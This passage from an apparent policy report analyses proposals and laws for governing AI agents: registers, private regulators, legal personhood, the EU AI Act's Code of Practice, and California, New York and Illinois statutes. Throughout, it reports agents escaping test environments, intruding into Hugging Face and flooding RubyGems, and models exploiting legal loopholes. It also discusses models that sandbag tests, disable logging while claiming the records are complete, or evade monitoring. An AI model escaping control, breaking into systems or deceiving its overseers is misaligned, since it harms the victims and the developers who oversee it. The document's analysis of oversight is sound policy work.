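Hadfield proposes a separate register for agents. Her example is a test suggested by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent receives $100,000 and has to make $1 million by selling goods online. The agent might hire people, set prices and sign contracts with suppliers. An unpaid supplier would need to know whom to sue. The register would list a person or company responsible for the agent, as company registers already list someone who accepts legal papers. If the agent broke the rules,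 the government could revoke its registration, and other businesses would have to stop dealing with it.

However, a register cannot show what an agent is doing, such as copying a customer database, even if it shows who built the agent and what they knew about it. Revoking an agent's registration also works only if the agent needs other people's cooperation. It does not stop an agent that breaks into a company's computers, because the company has no chance to check the registration first.

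The intrusion at Hugging Face shows another gap in Hadfield's model register, which applies to developers who want to deploy a model. OpenAI had not yet deployed the main model involved. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring registration before testing or training. A registration requirement is harder to apply to someone who downloads a model's published weights and runs them privately. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that does this for internal purposes should have to check the model's registration.

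These objections limit what registration can achieve, but they don't make it pointless. Hadfield presents it as a foundation for later rules. A car's number plate is useful even though it doesn't prevent speeding, but only if somebody sees the car, and registration likewise depends on someone observing the agent.

### Competing private regulators

Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a "regulatory market", meant to attract more expertise than governments can hire. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private companies to work out how AI developers should achieve them. Each developer must sign up with one of these companies and meet its requirements.

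The government would start by publishing the outcomes it requires and inviting private regulators to apply for licences. It might require that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, or that a model not raise the risk of terrorists making a biological weapon above the risk with existing tools. The private regulators would compete to develop good, inexpensive tests. A developer that lost its good standing with its regulator would face government penalties. A regulator whose methods failed to produce the required outcomes could lose its licence and therefore all its customers.

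Hadfield compares this to the supervision of American stockbrokers. A private body, FINRA, writes and enforces rules for its members, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. But FINRA has no competitors, so the government would have difficulty closing it. If there were several licensed regulators, the government could remove a bad one without leaving the industry unregulated.

Competition can also make regulators lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield expects the threat of losing a licence to outweigh the temptation to be lenient. That is believable for self-driving cars, because the government would soon see the effects of lax regulation in the accident figures. With biological weapons, the first clear evidence of poor regulation might be an attack.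 The government would therefore have to judge the quality of the tests beforehand, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to find in the private sector.

### Legal personhood for agents

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have this status although nobody thinks they are conscious, so the case for extending it to AI agents need not depend on whether the agents have feelings.

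Hadfield thinks legal personhood may become necessary for AI agents if they do a large share of business. Companies acquired personhood partly because tracing every transaction back to the individuals behind it was expensive, and agents that trade thousands of times a day could acquire it for the same reason.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the more ambitious proposal that AI systems be allowed to own property, make contracts and claim compensation. Salib and Goldstein worry that people and very capable AI systems could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leads each side to attack even though both would be better off if neither did. The rights are meant to let both sides gain more from trade than from conflict.

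For example, suppose trade with people is worth 1 unit a year to an AI system, and attacking them would gain it 10 units once but end all trade. If the system expects trade to last more than 10 years, it does better by keeping the peace. The argument is weaker if the system can take far more than 10 units, or if people soon have little left to offer it. The argument also requires a system that owns things and cares about keeping them, which a developer may be able to avoid building.

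A regulator would start by opening a register of agents with legal personality and requiring each to have assets or insurance. If an agent broke a contract or injured someone, the victim would sue the agent and collect from its assets. A court could also dissolve the agent, as courts dissolve companies.

Critics of legal personhood for AI agents worry most that firms could use it to avoid liability. A company could, for example, run each of its agents as a separate legal person with $1 million in assets. If one caused $50 million of damage, the victim would recover 2% of the loss and the company would keep the profits the agent had already earned. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of this kind of abuse in 2017.

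Lawmakers could require more insurance or make the company liable alongside its agent. The second option protects victims well, but they would again have to find the company behind the agent, and sparing them that search was a main reason for giving agents legal personhood.

Kolt has a different objection, also based on the history of companies. Once the law recognised companies, some became powerful enough to shape the law for their own purposes. Agents with property and the right to form organisations might do the same in pursuit of goals hostile to people.

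Legislatures have so far shown little enthusiasm for giving AI systems legal personality. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but by 2020 the Parliament had rejected legal personality for AI systems. Idaho and Utah have prohibited it by statute.

### Loopholes

Capable models may find loopholes in legal duties faster than legislatures can close them, whoever bears those duties. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues had a language model pursue assigned goals in simulations governed by real regulations from the past. The model rediscovered about 61% of the known loopholes without being asked to look for them. When the researchers changed a rule to close a loophole, the model adapted its strategy to the new wording.

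The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is much weaker than the best models of 2026. Its training data may have described some of the loopholes, so the figure is weaker evidence of how many new ones it could find. But people trying to avoid a rule often need only a known loophole that the legislature has overlooked.

Regulators are slow to respond even when people find the ways around their rules. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, based partly on how fast the chips exchanged data with one another. The chip maker Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the limit. The government tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia produced another chip, and in 2025 the government required a licence for that one too. An AI system could repeat this cycle in days, and cheap legal advice would let many small firms do the same.

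The comparison also gives grounds for optimism, because legislatures decide what counts as compliance. They can forbid an activity unless a regulator has approved it, which leaves fewer loopholes than a list of prohibitions. They can also use broad standards, as tax law does when it lets courts ignore transactions whose only purpose is to avoid tax. Governments could have the best models search a draft law for loopholes before it takes effect, and specialised tribunals could handle the extra disputes.

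These defences suit a few high-stakes areas, such as the training of the most capable models. Lawmakers could not easily rebuild the whole legal system in the same way, and broad standards make it harder for honest firms to know what they may do. Hernandez Delgado argues that a law-following agent will look for loopholes if it follows only the letter of the law, and that following the spirit of the law requires the kind of moral judgement that legal rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

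### Governance without a regulator

In *Governing Hyperobjects*, the economist Jason Potts (2025) thinks public regulation is the wrong approach altogether. He borrows the term "hyperobjects" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who uses it for things spread so widely across space and time that nobody can see the whole of them. Morton's main example is global warming, and Potts adds the internet, blockchains and AI.

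Potts bases his argument on control theory, the study of how feedback keeps a system near its target. A central bank, for example, measures inflation, compares it with a target and adjusts interest rates. This requires it to observe the economy and to have a reasonably good model of how the economy works. Potts argues that nobody can control AI from the outside in this way, because AI is already part of the economy and of the institutions that would regulate it. He also argues that AI changes too quickly for any stable model.

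Hadfield wants to make AI legible to the state so that the state can regulate it. Potts considers making AI legible, writing rules for it and enforcing them all "doomed to failure". He would rather have the people and machines that use a shared system govern it together, through rules built into the technology. One of his tools is the smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically when certain conditions are met. Agents that share computing power could use one to cut off any member that took more than its share.

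Rules built into the payment system could work well for agents from many countries that trade on the same platform, where no single government has authority over all of them. These rules also take effect immediately, whereas a court order might arrive months later.

But Potts concedes that a government can regulate any particular AI system as an ordinary object, and most AI laws regulate particular systems. Governments similarly limit emissions from power stations and cars, even though nobody can regulate the climate as a whole. His argument is stronger against attempts to predict AI's total effect on society than against a rule that a company must isolate its test environment.

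Potts's alternative also needs more observability than he acknowledges. He draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that the communities with lasting success usually had clear boundaries and members who monitored one another. Those conditions are hard to meet in a system that, by Potts's account, has no clear boundaries and is partly hidden from everyone.

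Rules in code can have loopholes too. In 2016 an attacker took roughly $50 million in cryptocurrency from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, by exploiting a flaw in its program. The program ran exactly as written, and the people who maintained the underlying blockchain had to agree to rewrite its records to recover the money.

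## The view that law can keep models observable and controllable, and the European rules built on it

Potts would leave AI to the people and machines that use it, whereas the European Union has put a single regulator in charge of the most capable models. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She was responding to incidents in which agents had escaped such control, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

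People who hold this view read the assumption that AI systems are observable, controllable tools as a standard that developers must meet. Under this standard, a model is unlawful if its developer cannot find out what it is likely to do or cannot stop it, much as an aircraft is unlawful if its maker cannot show that it flies safely.

Rules based on this view also shift the burden of proof from the victim, who bears it in a negligence case, to the developer, who must show in advance that the risk is acceptable. If nobody understands the model well enough to judge the risk, the developer has to wait to release it. The law can then act before a catastrophe, whereas liability applies only after harm occurs. But this requires a regulator that can tell good evidence from bad and keep a model off the market.

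### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and did not address models that thousands of different products might share. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, pointed out this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Lawmakers later added rules for the models themselves, and negotiators reached agreement in December 2023.

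The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use the model. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations).

A common rough estimate of this figure is six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the weights to 200 billion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

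Computation is easy to count but only roughly indicates what a model can do. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In 2025 the experts warned that hundreds of models might pass the computation threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

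Under Article 52, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack.

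Loss of control appears in recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, but not in the articles. The recital's list of possible systemic risks includes unintended problems in keeping a model aligned with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 is only a few lines long. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it. Its safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for each developer to write a framework for managing systemic risks and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. Before a model goes on the market, the developer must identify and analyse its risks, decide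 whether they are acceptable, reduce them if they are not, and report the results.

Every developer must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The developer writes scenarios for how each risk might happen and looks for possible causes.

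Some causes are capabilities, such as being able to "evade human oversight" or to recognise an evaluation. Others are propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems. The list also includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. European rules therefore already include the idea behind law-following AI, but they treat lawlessness as a risk to assess rather than giving the agent a duty to follow the law.

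To analyse the risks, the developer tests the model, sets out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. Tests must be reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside them. The testers have to minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time, which the Code suggests means at least 20 business days in most cases.

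Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process. The developer can skip this testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

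To decide whether risks are acceptable, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk and adds a safety margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worries an agent could do unauthorised work undetected by monitoring software. It sets the threshold for the dangerous tier at success in 20% of test runs. A new model succeeds in 12 of 100 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, and better testers might have got the model to succeed more often. If the developer uses a margin of 10 percentage points, it must treat the result as 22%, which puts the model in the dangerous tier.

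The developer must then add safeguards to reduce the risks and repeat the assessment, or not proceed. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring what the model produces, training it to refuse certain requests and giving access only to vetted users at first.

The developer sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has acted in good faith and sent an interim version. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. Developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed.

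Several of these steps are meant to keep the model's reasoning visible. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem, and the Code suggests removing training data that might make this text misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Outside evaluators should see the chain of thought where one exists. A developer should tell the AI Office if a new model's reasoning has become harder for people to read, but the Code does not forbid building such a model.

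Someone inside the company must also be responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the relevant rules, which assign separate responsibilities for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A large company can satisfy the monitoring rule by choosing an executive who does not also run research or product development, and who therefore has less to lose from delaying a launch.

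### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

Meta refused to sign the Code, but it must still meet Article 55 of the Act and show compliance in some other way. Signatories have an easier time because the Commission will mainly check whether they follow the Code and has promised them "increased trust".

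### What the Commission can do

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now take increasingly severe steps against a developer:

- It can request documents and other information under Article 91 and fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this as a preliminary step before formal proceedings.
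- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and the developer must give it access. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can do so even before release, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies that early.
- It can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
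- It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, which is five times 3% of its turnover. But the power to withdraw a model may matter more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single fine. A recall works well when the model runs on the developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can ban further distribution but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

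The AI Office needs staff to do this work. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people when enforcement began. That would bring its total to about 163 if staffing had not otherwise changed since late 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 200 people working on the Act, including 100 on AI safety.

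Employees can also report a developer to the AI Office anonymously, as those experts had recommended, and companies that build on a model can complain to it about the model's developer. The AI Office's complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of model developers, so a company whose computers an agent has entered has no formal way to make such a complaint unless it also builds on the developer's model.

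### The steps taken so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before the public learned of them, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August.

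One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments for testing advanced models itself and was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

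Virkkunen confirmed in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic each received one because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests are an early stage of enforcement. As of mid-October, the Commission had not announced a finding that either company had broken the law.

Going further would draw political backlash. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

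### Whether the Hugging Face breach was a "serious incident"

The breach at Hugging Face was the first major test of the duty to report incidents. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, but it is less clear that the Act required this. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). An AI system must have malfunctioned or been involved in an incident, and this must have caused, at least indirectly, one of four kinds of harm:

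| Harm | The breach at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | No sign of either |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law |
| Violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Nothing public points to a serious enough violation |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Only if "property" includes data and software |

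The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. In the rules on systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects. The agents damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

An agent counts as an AI system under the Act, so the breach probably meets the first half of the definition. The list of harms is the larger problem, because it suits a faulty medical device much better than an intruder that copies files.

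The Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat a "serious cybersecurity breach" as a serious incident, and the Code requires signatories to report one within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Both texts give the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as an example of such a breach. LawAI infers from "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, which would cover the Hugging Face incident.

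LawAI's broader reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a regulator can hardly oversee dangerous models if nobody tells it when those models break into companies. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A developer facing a fine could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for ignoring a duty that the Act does not clearly contain. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, and OpenAI did not report the incident. LawAI suspects legal uncertainty was at least part of the reason.

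It is also unclear whether the Act covered these models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing models. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

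The comparison is a good argument for such a rule but weaker evidence that the Act already contains one. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials a company plans, and nobody planned this one. Article 55 better supports the Commission because it requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development. On one reading, a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU must therefore comply from the start, even if the Commission can enforce the duty only after the launch.

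OpenAI may have had a duty to report the Hugging Face incident only because a model it had released happened to be involved. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI thinks that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to report the internal model's role too.

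LawAI wants the Commission to state that attacks by models count and to clarify that developers must report near misses that reveal a materially greater risk. It would also extend reporting to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, although it doubts that the current Act allows this. It also suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report an incident receive some protection from penalties.

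In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents assumes one system and one event, whereas serious harm may come from many systems reacting to one another. The Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 agents. However, the draft concerns high-risk systems under Article 73, and the law firm Freshfields notes that it does not address the separate duty for models. The objection applies less to the Code, because it asks developers to report the whole chain of events and covers incidents to which their model contributed indirectly.

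None of these changes would help with an incident the developer has not noticed. The five days begin when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and Anthropic took months to discover its own models' intrusions. The Code requires developers to look for incidents, for instance by monitoring use and reading press reports, but the press will not report an intrusion that the victim has also missed.

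### Naming loss of control without saying how to prevent it

The Code defines loss of control much more clearly than it explains how to prevent it. Its rules against theft of a model's weights are precise, calling for 256-bit encryption, a register of every device that holds a copy, and a review at least every six months of who has access. For loss of control, the developer chooses from a general list of example measures. One is a technique that gives "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. Researchers have not yet achieved such guarantees for large language models. Another is a defence against a model that undermines its other safeguards, but the Code does not describe one.

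The Code also does not require developers to show that they can quickly shut down all the agents they are running, although Article 14 requires a way to halt high-risk systems safely. The Code does require isolated test environments, but to stop models from copying their own weights rather than to stop agents from breaking into other companies.

The Code is deliberately general because a list of methods from 2025 would soon be out of date. It requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and leaves room for better safeguards. If no safeguard is good enough, the developer must not develop the model further or sell it. Such a strict prohibition can prevent loss of control even when nobody knows how to make a model controllable.

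But developers write the criteria for that prohibition themselves. The developer in the example above had to stop because it set the dangerous tier at 20%. A competitor that set it at 50% could release the same model with the same test results. The AI Office can challenge the competitor's justification, but the Code contains no common threshold for it to cite. A shared minimum for each tier would be a considerable improvement, even if the first version were somewhat arbitrary.

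OpenAI's agents escaped even though the company had signed the Code. This shows that signing the Code is poor evidence that a company can control its agents, but it proves little about the rules themselves until the Commission decides whether OpenAI followed them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who calls current safeguards "entirely inadequate".

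According to Euronews, members of the Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warned Virkkunen in October that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. If they are right, a safety margin wide enough for one model may be too narrow for the next, and developers will have to widen it before they know how wide it needs to be.

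## Audits, incident reports and safety cases in the United States, China and the United Kingdom

The American states that regulate advanced AI do so less strictly than the European Union. They mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but require them to publish how they make that decision and to report serious incidents. California's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

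### California's shutdown requirement

Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, defines this as stopping the training run, the model, and every copy or modified version that the developer controls.

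The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions that would trigger a shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, a hospital network that used the model to dispatch ambulances might need a replacement before the shutdown. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down models run by their biggest customers.

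This duty was more direct than any in the EU's Code of Practice. But it covered only copies the developer controls, so it would not have applied to other people's copies of a model with published weights.

The bill would also have required annual independent audits and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it, which would have helped victims find out whose agent attacked them. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those maximums would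 have been $20 million and $60 million.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman told lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" and endanger open-source models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but it suggests requiring an off switch for more models rather than dropping the requirement.

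### Published frameworks and incident reports

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In the framework, the developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results would concern it, based on thresholds it chooses itself, and how it would respond. The law has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

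The law explicitly addresses loss of control. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the incident involves the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

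Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

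Only the deception clause applies before anyone is hurt. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and the behaviour must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation, and violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

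Suppose an agent turns off the software that records its actions and tells its developer that the records are complete. California would require the developer to report this if it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. But an agent that leaves its test environment through an unguarded network connection has not necessarily deceived anyone. If it then copies another company's files, causing $5 million in losses but no injuries, the developer may have nothing to report. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face therefore fits California's definition almost as badly as the EU's, though for a different reason. California expressly counts intangible property, which probably includes data, but the loss has to exceed $1 billion.

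SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers' frameworks must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and cover only what the developer chose to assess.

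New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

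New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and write further rules. If that office sees several developers make the same mistake, it could write a rule in response without waiting for the legislature. California has no equivalent office that can write rules for the whole law, although its Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions each year.

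New York limits penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original bill allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine is 200 times as large. Publicity and the threat of further lawsuits may therefore influence large developers more than the penalty.

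### Independent audits

Under the laws described so far, officials mostly read what developers write about themselves. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. Illinois requires one under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later.

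Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer hires an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the premises without taking notes.

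The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

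The Illinois act limits the audit to its section on frameworks, published reports and truthful statements, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline. The act gives officials access to the audit report "with redactions", whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the full version. Another clause in the Illinois act implies that officials may sometimes hold an unredacted copy, so the legislature may not have settled whether they can see the full report.

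California Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The trade publication CIO Dive explains that SB 813 governs how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. CIO Dive describes the two laws as a framework for assessments that, unlike the Illinois law, does not require one every year.

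| Law | Who looks | At what | How often | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer; state officials read its reports | Catastrophic risks, incidents, compliance with its own framework | At each release; normally every three months for internal use; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer; a new state office reads its reports | The same | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
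| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, state officials and an independent auditor | The same; the auditor checks the framework, published reports and internal controls | As in New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | The auditor recommends changes; the state can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent assessors and registered auditors | Compliance with state law | When a company seeks an assessment or another law requires one | Depends on the law the company broke |

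None of the three laws on developers automatically requires a developer to stop training or withdraw a model after a bad safety finding. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating there without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement contains contact and ownership details and is not evidence that their models are safe.

### Federal opposition and the White House Accord

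In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order uses lawsuits by the Department of Justice and cuts to states' federal broadband funding. The order does not itself displace any of these laws, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. A court would have to strike the statute down or Congress would have to override it. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

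The state laws also allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, officials can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal system instead. Illinois treats a developer that meets an approved federal standard as complying with its whole act, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits.

The nearest federal counterpart is a set of voluntary promises that courts cannot enforce as such. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump said they would "self-police", according to the Associated Press.

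The accord may still have some legal effect through state law. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have carried out the accord's audit might therefore violate SB 53, even though the audit is voluntary.

### Government testing in China and Britain

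China treats loss of control as a risk in official policy, but few of its binding rules address it. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, is advisory. Its new principle on preventing loss of control calls for guarding against risks that threaten human survival and keeping AI under human control. These aims are broader than California's definition, which is based on a single incident and a number of victims. But the framework sets no test result above which a developer must stop.

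China's binding rules are stricter about what models say. Under measures from 2023, providers of public chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers should draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The questions cover topics such as discrimination and threats to state power. The test examines an agent's answers and not what it does with other software, so an agent with a perfect score could still break into another company's computers.

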